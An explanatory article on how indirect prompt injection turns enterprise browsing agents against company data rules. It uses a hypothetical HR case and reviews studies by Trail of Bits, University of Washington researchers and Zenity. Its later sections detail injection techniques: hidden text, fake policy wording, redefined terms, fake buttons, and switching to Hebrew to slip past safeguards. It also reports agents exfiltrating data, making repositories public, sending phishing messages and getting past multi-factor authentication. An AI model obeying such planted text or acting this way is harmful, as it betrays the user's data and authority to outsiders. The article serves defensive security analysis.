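# How malicious content turns an enterprise browsing agent's context against data-access rules

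## Browsing agents at work and the rules on company data

A browsing agent is a language model that completes tasks for a user in a web browser by reading pages, clicking, typing, filling in forms and moving between sites. Some agents are whole browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, while others are browser extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. In an office, the agent typically works in a browser where an employee is already logged in to email, file storage, the personnel system and other systems the job requires.

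An enterprise browsing agent is useful mostly because it can read from several company systems, but this access also puts the data in them at risk. Companies keep these systems apart and attach different rules to each. The agent brings their contents together in one context, and anyone who can put text on a page the agent reads has some chance of steering what happens to those contents.

### How the agent works, and on whose rights

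The agent runs in a loop. It reads the current page and adds what it read to its context, which is all the instructions, pages, tool results, earlier conversation and saved memories the model can draw on at that step. It then chooses an action, which the browser carries out. The page changes or another one opens, and the loop starts again.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how these agents work from the perspective of someone who runs and sells one. Some agents receive a screenshot of the page. Others receive the accessibility tree, an outline of headings, buttons and text boxes that browsers maintain for screen readers, and some receive both. Each element in the outline has a number, and the model acts by writing a short structured command, such as one to type a given text into element 39. Whatever text the model puts in that command goes into the box.

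*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction history that records the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at each step, so data from one site can stay available after the agent has moved to another. Vardanyan favours a compressed history over a full set of snapshots, but his reasons are speed, cost and reliability. A compressed history can still hold a salary figure, and probably will if the figure mattered to the earlier task.

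The agent's rights come from the browser session. When a person logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends with every later request, and the server treats whoever presents the token as that person. Trail of Bits examined several agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) and found that they automatically reuse these cookies for the agent's requests. (The firm does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.) So the personnel system usually has no separate account for the agent and no separate list of what the agent may see, because the agent uses the employee's account. Products differ in how much of the user's access they give the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) and found that in the most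 capable ones, the agent appears to operate the browser much as a human user would.

### A manager, two confidential sources and a form

In a hypothetical case, an HR manager at a mid-sized manufacturer administers pay, so she has an account on the salary portal. She also sits on the small team preparing to buy a competitor, where she plans what happens to the competitor's staff. That gives her access to the deal memo, which contains the target's name, a price range and the planned announcement date. The memo is labeled "Highly Confidential" and includes a line restricting it to the acquisition team.

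One morning she asks her browsing agent to compare this year's salary bands in the portal with last year's, then to list the open staffing questions from the memo. Both are ordinary parts of her job. Later in the same session, she opens a web questionnaire from a supplier hoping to sell payroll software to the company and tells the agent to fill it in. The form has fields for headcount, a billing contact and a preferred start date, and a free-text box for remarks.

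The page also contains instructions, worded like guidance on completing the form, for AI assistants to enter current pay by grade and any planned change of ownership in the remarks box. The manager does not notice them. They may be in white text on a white background, or in help text that nobody reads. The supplier may have written them, or someone who broke into the supplier's site. Wang and colleagues treat those as one case because either party controls the whole page. A weaker attacker, who can only post a comment on somebody else's page, controls only part of it.

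By now the salary bands and the memo are both in the agent's context, and so is the passage.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in a benchmark where HR portals are one of ten kinds of source (the page that data come from) and Google Forms questionnaires are one of five kinds of sink (the page that data go to). With hand-written instructions planted in the questionnaire, the open-source browser BrowserOS, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, copied the targeted HR data into the form in 81% of runs. The pages and personal data were synthetic, and the attack was always present, so this figure doesn't measure how often such attacks happen to real companies. It does suggest that an agent in the manager's position cannot be relied on to notice that something is wrong.

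### What permission to read leaves open

No one in this story seems to have broken an access rule. An access policy determines who may read or change a piece of data. The most familiar way to implement one is to give each file an access list, which records the people and programs that may open it and in what way. Listing every person by name is tedious in a large firm, so administrators usually grant rights to roles ("HR administrator", "acquisition team member") and assign people to the roles. Either way, the check mainly considers the person and the file, and either allows or denies access. It allows the manager to access both the portal and the memo.

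A data-handling policy governs what people may do with data they are allowed to read, including whether they may copy, summarise or send it, and to whom. Checking an action against the policy requires at least five inputs: the person, the data, the act, the recipient and the purpose. Changing any one of them can change the answer. For example, the manager may send the salary bands to the finance director for next year's budget, but she may not send them to a supplier, or to the finance director for personal reasons.

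Companies commonly write such rules down in two ways. One is the sensitivity label, a mark such as "Internal" or "Confidential" that ties a document to a set of handling rules. Depending on the software, the label may only inform the reader, or it may turn on encryption or block forwarding. The label is usually attached to the file, so if someone retypes a sentence from the document into a web form, the label doesn't go with it.

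Under the stricter need-to-know rule, even a person with the right rank or role should see the material only if a current task requires it. Acquisition teams work this way, which is why the manager can open the memo but her own superior in HR perhaps cannot. European data-protection law has a related principle, purpose limitation, under which an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use them for an incompatible one. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum generalises the idea in her account of privacy, contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting it came from.

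In practice, software has enforced the first kind of policy, while the second has relied heavily on employees. An access list could be crude because a person who read a memo then decided whether to pass it on, knowing what it was for and what would happen to her if she leaked it. When the agent fills in the form, no person makes that decision. Entering text in the remarks box is one more action in the agent's loop, and no step in that loop looks up the five inputs.

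The manager is not allowed to send pay data to the supplier, so the agent is not allowed to send it for her, even if it may do whatever she may do. She also gave the agent less authority than she has herself. She asked for a completed form, and nothing in her request suggested that the answer should include the morning's work.

Trail of Bits treats the model provider's servers as a separate zone because data that the agent reads goes there and leaves the user's control. If an outside company runs the model, opening the memo with the agent already transfers its contents to a third party, even before the questionnaire appears. The employer may have a contract that covers this transfer, or may never have considered it. The memo's access list does not settle whether the transfer is allowed, because it records only that the manager may read the file.

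### Page text that works as an instruction

The passage in the questionnaire is an indirect prompt injection, which means it puts instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, most discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model fetches web pages or opens mail, a third party can plant instructions where the model is likely to find them. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based assistant, which could read the open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The systems they tested are long out of date, but newer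 work still relies mostly on their explanation that such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

Well-written database software keeps data, such as a customer's name, separate from commands, such as a query. A language model receives the manager's request, the salary table and the supplier's help text together as one long text. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that an agent should trust the system's developer most, then the company that deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages and everything else that tools return. Chu writes that most implementations implicitly give the environment high trust, and that tool output typically returns to the context with no label showing its source. Chu calls this principal trust inversion.

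"Inversion" seems the right word for the architecture, because whether the model obeys the passage in the questionnaire depends only on how the model reads it. The word may be a little strong for what a given model does. Developers warn their models about injected text (BrowserOS includes such a warning in its standing instructions), and a model may well ignore the passage.

### The confused deputy

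Computer security had a name for this kind of problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

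*The Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, retells the case with access lists. The list on the billing file lets the compiler write to it and keeps ordinary users out. The system checks whether the compiler may write there, and the check succeeds, so the company loses its billing records even though the list worked correctly.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular write. He also considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in the system directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put one there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and each new one would mean changing the compiler. Hardy also noted that the code for debugging output was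 correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Similarly, a feature that summarises web pages is fairly harmless in a browser with no logins, but can become harmful once the browser is logged in to accounts, even if the feature's code stays the same.

The supplier cannot open the salary portal, but the agent can, using the manager's cookies, so the author of the injected passage only has to describe what to fetch. As with the compiler at Tymshare, someone without access names the target, and a program with access acts on it. The agent is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler, because a web page can set the agent's task, while Hardy's user could only supply a file name to a program whose job was otherwise fixed.

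Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would have needed a token from the user to write the debugging output, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had none to give. In the manager's case, the agent would start the questionnaire with access to only the form and a few company details, not the portal or the memo. That would work, but it would give up much of what people want from an assistant that can see all their tabs.

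### Why the same-origin policy does not catch it

Browsers have long had to run code from parties that distrust one another, and their main protection is the same-origin policy. Barth's *The Web Origin Concept* (2011) set out the policy's terms as an internet standard. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Content from two pages with the same origin can interact freely, but if any of the three parts differs, a script from one page generally cannot read the other. A script on the supplier's questionnaire therefore cannot read the salary portal in the next tab.

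The policy generally forbids reading from another origin but permits sending to one, because, as Barth explains, a browser that blocked all cross-origin requests would stop people from following links. Allowing sending is tolerable partly because a hostile page cannot send secrets that it is unable to read.

An agent reads the portal as the user, then types what it read into a form on the supplier's page and submits it. Users submit forms all day, and no script has accessed data across origins, so the browser has nothing to block.

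The policy also never applied to users themselves. Wang and colleagues distinguish manual flows, where a person copies from one page and pastes into another, from automated ones, where software moves the data without the person's explicit involvement. The policy is meant to stop only automated flows. Wang and colleagues classify the agent's copying as automated, which seems correct for the questionnaire, since the manager never decided to send anyone the salary bands. The classification will not always be so clear. If she had asked for "whatever the supplier needs to give us a quote", moving some data between sites would have been the purpose of the request.

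The same-origin policy cannot simply be applied to browsing agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that a request may require the agent to combine several sites or open tabs, so it needs to see across origins much as the browser itself does. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, similarly observes that agents often have to work across the boundaries set by site isolation, a related defence that renders different sites in separate processes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that when an agent has this access, the same-origin policy, which browser code used to enforce, is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

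Even a perfectly enforced origin rule would fit company data badly. The deal memo and the canteen menu may sit on the same file-storage host and so share an origin. Barth saw the same mismatch at universities, where all students' home pages can share one origin. But the headcount that the manager wants in the questionnaire comes from an internal system, so it has to cross origins. An origin identifies where data came from, but not how confidential they are or who may have them. Some browsers once experimented with tracking data as they moved and stopping them from leaking, but according to Barth those designs proved difficult to implement at the time.

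### Extraction and reframing

The manager's request can lead to two kinds of harm. One is extraction, which means moving internal data to a person or place not entitled to it. Here, the agent enters the salary bands in the remarks box and submits the form, which sends them to the supplier. Trail of Bits break such attacks into parts that an attacker can combine. Planting text in the agent's context is enough to feed the user false information. If the agent can also send requests to outside sites, the attacker can extract the conversation. If it can also fetch private data from sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can extract that data too. The manager's session has all of these parts, and she supplied the private data herself hours earlier, for good reasons.

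Reframing means changing the wording, form, label, audience or stated purpose of data so that a rule on the original no longer catches it, or so that it misleads a reader. Suppose the agent copies nothing from the memo but writes in the remarks box that the company expects to take on several hundred additional staff in the spring, after a change in group structure, and would like pricing to match. That sentence has no label, doesn't name the target and shares no phrase with the memo, so software searching outgoing text for the memo's wording will find nothing. A supplier who follows the industry could still infer a fair amount from it.

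"Reframing" is a working term, not an established category in the security literature. It is probably closest to what Greshake and colleagues call manipulated content, where an injected instruction makes a model summarise a document wrongly or choose its sources selectively. Trail of Bits produced an example with planted text that made the agent describe a document as being about butterfly species whenever the user asked for a summary. In both cases the harm lies in what a reader comes to believe. Reframing also has to cover accurate restatements, which can do damage by leaving out the rule that applied to the original.

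The two harms often occur together, as they do in the sentence about additional staff, but reframing can happen without an outsider receiving anything. For example, the agent might summarise the memo in a planning note, leave off the label and save the note in a folder that all of HR can open. Nothing has left the company, but a colleague who later wants to quote the note in an email has no way of telling that it came from the memo.

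## What a browsing agent accumulates and what it can reach

The HR manager added the salary bands and the deal memo to her agent's context by asking about them. A browsing agent also takes in material nobody asked it to read, and keeps some of it long after the task ends. Products differ in what they collect, how long they keep it, and how much of it they show the user.

### The stores of context

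The first store is the interaction history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish the chat context, the visible text of the current conversation, from the chat history, all the user's past conversations with the agent. Opening a new chat clears the context, but the history usually stays in the user's account. Of the seven browsers they tested, only Claude for Chrome did not seem to save conversations there.

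The messages a user can scroll back through may reveal little of what the model received. Firefox's AI Mode is unusually transparent, because its "Summarize page" button puts the page's text in a prompt that the user can read in the chat window. With Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to infer from the agent's answers what it had received.

Open tabs are a second store. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome*, the Gemini assistant receives the content of the current tab by default, and the user can add up to ten more. A check mark and a glowing underline show which tabs she is sharing. She can remove a tab at any time, but a new chat shares the current one again unless she changes the setting. If she shares a tab showing a Google document, Gemini may also use her account in Workspace, Google's office suite, to read the entire document, including parts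 the tab has not loaded.

Many pages also contain frames, which display other pages, often from other sites, such as advertisements or payment forms. The user sees one page, and an agent that reads frames reads all of it when she asks for a summary. Wang and colleagues describe how this can leak data without an attacker. If the user asks the agent to summarize everything on the page and put the summary in a text box on the outer page, the outer site receives the frame's contents. Every agent in the Washington tests also read text that the user had scrolled out of view, and Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden page elements as well.

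All seven browsers gave their agents pages as they appear to the logged-in user, though Atlas's Agent Mode, in which the agent operates the browser itself, did so only after the user switched on a "logged in" setting. The agent keeps this access for as long as the login lasts. The user knows which page she opened, but she may not realise that the agent can also use her open session in the personnel system.

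Browsing history can be sensitive even without the pages themselves. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lets the Codex agent work in a user's own Chrome. In the extension's documentation, OpenAI warns that history may include internal web addresses, search terms and activity from other signed-in devices. An address containing the competitor's name could reveal the acquisition. Codex asks permission each time before using the history, and users cannot make that permission permanent. If the user agrees, relevant entries become part of the task's context, and OpenAI warns that malicious page content raises the risk of Codex copying them somewhere unintended.

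Chat memory carries details from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Atlas had a separate store of "browser memories" for users who opted in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's servers summarised pages, deleted the page contents immediately and deleted the summaries within seven days, but the memories made from those summaries could last longer. Users could view and archive these memories. Deleting the related browsing history removed them, but deleting chats did not. Filters were meant to keep out items such as bank account numbers, medical records and financial information, but they might have let through details of a planned change of ownership.

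An employee may have less control over chat retention than a private user. Google says that an administrator controls the retention settings for work accounts, and that users may not be able to see how long Gemini keeps their chats.

Connectors are standing links to services such as mail, calendar and file storage that let the agent fetch data with no page open. OpenAI says its Google connector is subject to the user's Google permissions and the workspace's settings, so it can generally reach what the employee can. ChatGPT may also store eligible information from the connector in its memory, although OpenAI notes that some sensitive sources block new memories. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may use data from connected apps to complete a task on a website and may share the user's information with that site.

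### Trust zones and the paths between them

Trail of Bits' model divides the places this material can go into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's local state. Third-party servers run the language model if an outside company provides it. Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and malicious documents.

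Every tool the agent uses moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unsafe movements into four classes, shown here with examples from the manager's session.

| Class | Movement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | The agent reads the hidden text in the supplier's questionnaire |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origin to chat context, and on to the model provider | The agent reads the salary portal |
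| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context to browsing origin | The agent logs the manager in to a site or adds to her browsing history |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context to external network | The agent submits the questionnaire |

Trail of Bits used only INJECTION, planting text in a shared code snippet and in a PDF, to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon or recommend a fictitious company.

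Adding REV_CTX_IN lets an attacker change the user's browser state. In one demonstration, a malicious page contained a login link for an account the attacker controlled. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and silently logged her in to that account. Someone in the manager's position might then upload a staffing plan to what she believed was her own file storage. The same combination can fill a user's history with pages she never chose to visit.

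INJECTION combined with CTX_OUT can expose the conversation and other data, including data from the site that carries the attack. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary of her messages, the agent collected contact names or message snippets for the attacker. Trail of Bits lists Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub among the other sites open to this kind of attack. This is a concern for employers because a Slack workspace can hold an outsider's message and a confidential discussion under one origin.

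With CTX_IN as well, the attacker no longer depends on what the user has already opened, since the agent can fetch pages from other sites where she has a login. Personalised pages can help the attacker even when they contain no obvious secret. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, work out the user's city from the results and open a web address containing the city's name.

The model describes technical paths but not whether their use is permitted. Reading the salary portal is CTX_IN whether the manager wants a comparison or an attacker wants the figures, and submitting the questionnaire is CTX_OUT even if it contains only the headcount she meant to send. The model also doesn't fit harm inside a company very well. If an agent summarises the deal memo in a note for all of HR, it moves data from one browsing origin into the chat context and then into another origin, or perhaps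 back into the same one, without using the external network.

### Seven browsers on test pages

A study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington shows which products open which paths. They tested the latest stable versions on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. Their test pages, on two domains, said which animals a fictional person named Alice likes. For example, the outer page mentioned cats, while a frame inside it mentioned horses. If they asked an agent about the outer page and it answered that Alice likes horses, it had read the frame.

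The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it at least once, and when an agent did not comply, they tried at least three more times in new chats. The results therefore show what an agent sometimes does, but not how often. Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones, because a model may decline to do something that the software would allow. The researchers also chose settings that favoured action, using Atlas's Agent Mode with the user's logins and setting Claude for Chrome to act without asking.

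| Agent | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page at the user's request | Uses chat history across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | Yes |
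| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

The columns follow no common rule. Copilot freely read tabs from different origins but did not appear to detect frames. Comet detected frames but had restricted access to tabs, and its memory partly undid that restriction. Near the end of the experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet to list all the animals Alice likes, and it correctly named seven from earlier conversations and pages. A company that tested only whether Comet could read across tabs would have missed what it could recall from memory.

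Two products, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, could also read what a user had typed into a password field, even though the screen shows only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside a frame from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous capability an agent might have, because it lets arbitrary code run with that page's access.

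They then built a complete data theft against Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another origin, a simplified injection and a form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent summarised both the page and the frame and typed the result into the form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame taking data from the page around it. That version is probably more serious for a company, because sensitive sites often block other sites from framing them, while an internal page may well contain an outside advertisement or widget.

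Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack because they could read the frame and type into the form, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find an injection that worked on them. In a basic test, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified, and the page told it to fill in two text fields. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, and the other three refused. The researchers had not set out to develop sophisticated injections, so the refusals show only that these models resisted a crude attempt.

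### How the vendors replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity did not reply, but according to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity also declined the report.

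OpenAI's objection describes the study accurately. The Atlas attack used a simplified injection, and in the basic test the user had practically invited the agent to obey the page, so neither result shows how often Atlas would have followed hidden text against its user's wishes. But the study examined what a successful injection could reach, and a vendor can restrict that reach before anyone demonstrates a better injection. Google has accepted the underlying point about design, acknowledging in a post on Chrome's security that a compromised agent free to interact with arbitrary sites can amount to a bypass of site isolation.

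Zenity, a security company, later used injections in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts to hijack agents in Atlas, Comet, Edge, Chrome and Claude's extension, SC Media reported from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In Atlas, the agent made a user's private GitHub repositories public. The attacks had different targets from the frames in the Washington study, so they do not replicate its result, but they are evidence that injection can succeed in practice. Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported to it. The other vendors told Zenity that they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or did not think them worth fixing.

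### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* scheduled the browser to stop working on August 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) covered the launch on October 21, 2025, so Atlas lasted less than ten months, not the 20 that SC Media reported.

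The agent moved to other products, which differ in what they can reach. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that has its own cookies and cannot use the tabs, history or logins on the user's device. The user has to sign in to each site separately, and the session then persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. OpenAI says the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app also keeps its own state.

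The Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, and OpenAI's example of its use is reading an internal dashboard. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* reports that users can now refer to several open tabs at once, which Atlas could not reliably do in the Washington tests. A company that allowed Atlas and now allows the extension may therefore have given the agent more to read, even though Atlas is gone.

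The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* (2026) reported that Google announced Auto Browse as part of a workplace version of Chrome at its Cloud Next conference. Google's undated page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, still lists the feature as unavailable to managed users, so an employer would have to check its own accounts. Anthropic now offers business customers a browser inside its Claude desktop app as an alternative to the Chrome extension. Copilot in Edge would not act on pages in the Washington tests, but in Zenity's demonstration a calendar invitation sent it to a malicious website, so Edge may have changed too.

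### What the context offers an attacker

The most obvious target is data, which in the manager's session includes the salary bands and the memo. Her history and connected mailbox may hold more than either. The supplier can ask about any planned change of ownership without knowing that the memo exists.

The context also lets the agent act with the user's authority, and misuse of that authority can do more harm than a single leak. In Zenity's GitHub attack, the agent used the owner's rights to change the access policy, after which anyone could read the code without an agent. Multi-factor authentication may not prevent such misuse. In another Zenity demonstration, Claude's extension got through it by waiting for the one-time passcode to arrive in the user's email.

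An attacker can use the agent's knowledge to make a request plausible. A finance director would probably ignore a stranger who asked for the acquisition budget, but an agent that has read the memo could send the same request from the manager's account, with the project's name and the right announcement date. Zenity got Claude's extension to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge, and details from the agent's context would make such emails harder to recognise. The same knowledge may also affect the agent's judgement, since a form with fields for pay by grade looks less odd in a session already about pay.

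Finally, an attacker's text can persist in the agent's context. Even if the manager closes the questionnaire for good, a sentence from it could remain in her chat history or the agent's memory. Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mingled information from different origins, probably because they were revising and compressing their memory. A supplier's sentence that survived this process could reappear weeks later with no sign that the supplier wrote it.

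## How web content gets its instructions followed

The hidden text in the supplier's questionnaire does harm only if the agent reads it and acts on it. An attacker can easily get the text read, because the agent reads nearly everything its user works with. It takes more skill to make the agent act on the text, mostly in making it look like part of the job the user has just given.

### Where the text enters

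An attacker can use any field that the agent reads and outsiders can write to. On the attacker's own site, that means the whole page. On other sites, it may be a comment, a review or a profile.

Mail and calendars suit an attack on a company better, because the sender can pick the employee and the text arrives in a system where she is already logged in. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single crafted email made the assistant send out company data. A shared document works in much the same way, as Trail of Bits showed with its planted PDF.

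An attacker can hide instructions for an AI browser in a link without changing the site it leads to. In an attack called HashJack, the security company Cato Networks hid an instruction in a web address, and AI browsers then displayed wrong medication doses while the user was on a trusted pharmaceutical site. Copilot, Comet and Gemini were all susceptible, according to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*.

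People rarely notice instructions planted in web pages. Chen and colleagues built a testing tool that can place an instruction in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, or in an element styled to be invisible. It can also work the instruction into an ordinary-looking paragraph. A reader might well take that paragraph for an editor's note, and a check for invisible text would miss it.

### Why a list of approved sites leaves the problem in place

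Some companies restrict their agents to an allowlist of approved sites, which keeps the agents away from an attacker's own pages. But Chen and colleagues point out that any wiki page, comment field or outside widget on an approved site is still a possible entry point if an attacker can write to it. The manager's company would surely approve its own intranet, file storage and mail. Contractors may be able to edit the intranet wiki, suppliers can share files to the storage, and anyone can send mail.

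An allowlist approves whole sites, but one approved site can contain text from thousands of authors, any of whom could write malicious instructions. HashJack can bring an outsider's text even to a page that no outsider can edit.

Companies may also overestimate their allowlists because of how they test them. Most benchmarks put the hostile text on mock pages that the allowlist blocks, so testers have to relax the allowlist and are no longer testing it as deployed. Chen and colleagues' tool instead intercepts the real page from an approved site and inserts one of 820 known attack texts before the agent receives it. They describe the tool but report no attack rates, so their case against allowlists rests on reasoning about who can post content on which sites.

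An allowlist can still stop particular attacks. The calendar attack described below sent the agent to the attackers' website for further instructions and then sent the stolen data to an outside address. An allowlist would have blocked both steps, forcing the attackers to fit all their instructions into the invitation and find a way to send the data out through an approved site.

### How the wording is fitted to the task

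In the crudest injections, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. This request openly conflicts with the user's, and developers train models to detect such conflicts. A more careful attacker words the text to hide the conflict.

One approach is to write the instruction as company policy. The supplier's hidden text might state that, under the customer's purchasing rules, a request for a quote must include current pay by grade. An agent at work is supposed to follow its employer's rules, which it normally reads in its standing instructions or on the intranet. A sentence stating a rule looks much the same whoever wrote it. A manager reading the text herself would wonder why a supplier was quoting her own company's rules. The model might also notice this, but nothing in the agent's loop makes it check the source.

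An attacker can also change what a word in the user's request means without changing the request itself. The manager types "summarise this page", and the page defines a summary as including material from other tabs. Models have good reason to respect definitions in documents, because a model that ignored a contract's definition of "the Supplier" would misread the contract. The mistake is applying a document's definition to a word in the user's request. The planted text in Trail of Bits' butterfly example had a similar effect.

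An attacker can also present the unwanted action as a necessary step in the task. Agents constantly come across steps that their users never mentioned, such as closing a cookie notice or finding a button that has moved. Someone who asks for a completed form wants the agent to handle these steps, so the agent has to follow some directions from the page. A rule against following any of them would make the agent useless, and the attacker's step looks like just another part of the task.

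Finally, a fictional frame, such as a game, can change how the model interprets a step. The model may treat copying a password to a stranger as part of the game, like copying a code to the next level of a puzzle, rather than as theft.

### A meeting invitation that opened local files

The best-documented case of a false step comes from Zenity Labs. On March 3, 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of weaknesses in agentic browsers. The name adapts "ClickFix", a scam that tricks people into carrying out harmful actions themselves. The part of the family called PerplexedBrowser covers the attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser.

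Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one of these attacks in detail. The researchers sent a calendar invitation from one Google account they controlled to another. The description began with plausible details of a job interview, including names, an agenda and a time. Below many blank lines, they had added text formatted to look like a button on the page and a note saying the real accept button was broken. Like the agents Vardanyan describes, Comet works from numbered page elements, and it treated the fake button as a real one. The researchers had also extracted Comet's standing instructions, and they copied the format of its internal reminders.

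When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed the false button to the researchers' website. The instructions there described the task as a treasure hunt and were in Hebrew, because the researchers had found that another language bypassed the safeguards more easily. Comet followed them into the computer's own files, which any browser can display, and read a file of dummy credentials. It then opened a web address containing what it had read, which sent the data to the researchers' server.

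Zenity Labs call the technique intent collision because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan and cannot reliably tell them apart. They also call the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim never clicks on anything malicious, though she does have to ask the agent to handle the invitation. In one version, Comet issued a warning after the data had been sent out, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

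The Zenity Labs researchers refined the attack's wording against their own test account, with no limit on attempts. A real attacker could do the same, and would then need only one try against the target. The researchers describe the finished attack as reliable across many harmless requests, but they give no success rate, so its reliability is hard to compare with other results.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 22, 2025. Perplexity classed it as critical and in January 2026 blocked the agent from opening local file addresses, whatever the model decides. Within days Zenity Labs found that adding a prefix to the address bypassed the block. Perplexity patched that too, and Zenity Labs confirmed the fix on February 13. The block protects local files even if the model is completely deceived, which better training could not guarantee. But it does little to prevent the deception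 itself. It would not stop an invitation from sending the agent to a web-based salary portal, although Perplexity also made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions.

A related attack used Comet to reach the user's password manager, 1Password, while it was unlocked, and could take individual passwords or the whole account. According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the root cause was Comet's design, not 1Password's own product. Zenity says Perplexity addressed the problem on the browser's side before publication. The Decoder, however, reported that some of the two companies' fixes were optional and that the default configuration remained exposed.

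### Five products and a dispute about what counts as a flaw

Zenity demonstrated attacks of the same kind on five products at Black Hat in August 2026. CTech reported that their effects ranged from stolen information to control of the user's device.

In one attack on Atlas, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user asked the agent to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment planted in the thread sent the agent to a malicious page and then to WhatsApp, where it sent phishing messages to all her contacts. In another attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

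The attack on Claude began with invisible text in an email, which the agent read when the user asked for a summary of her latest messages. Claude's safeguards should block openly malicious code, so Zenity put the code in a software package on its own server and had Claude load the package through a harmless-looking command. The code ran inside the user's logged-in session, copied her inbox to the attacker and could share every file in her Google Drive with the attacker's account. For a company, the file sharing may be the most harmful of these actions, because it continues after the session ends.

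SecurityWeek reported that the flaws in Atlas and Claude remained unpatched, unlike Google's. OpenAI had acknowledged the report in January 2026. Anthropic had received its reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a category for reports that a vendor finds useful but does not think require a fix. The retirement of Atlas ends the issue for that product but does not address the criticism.

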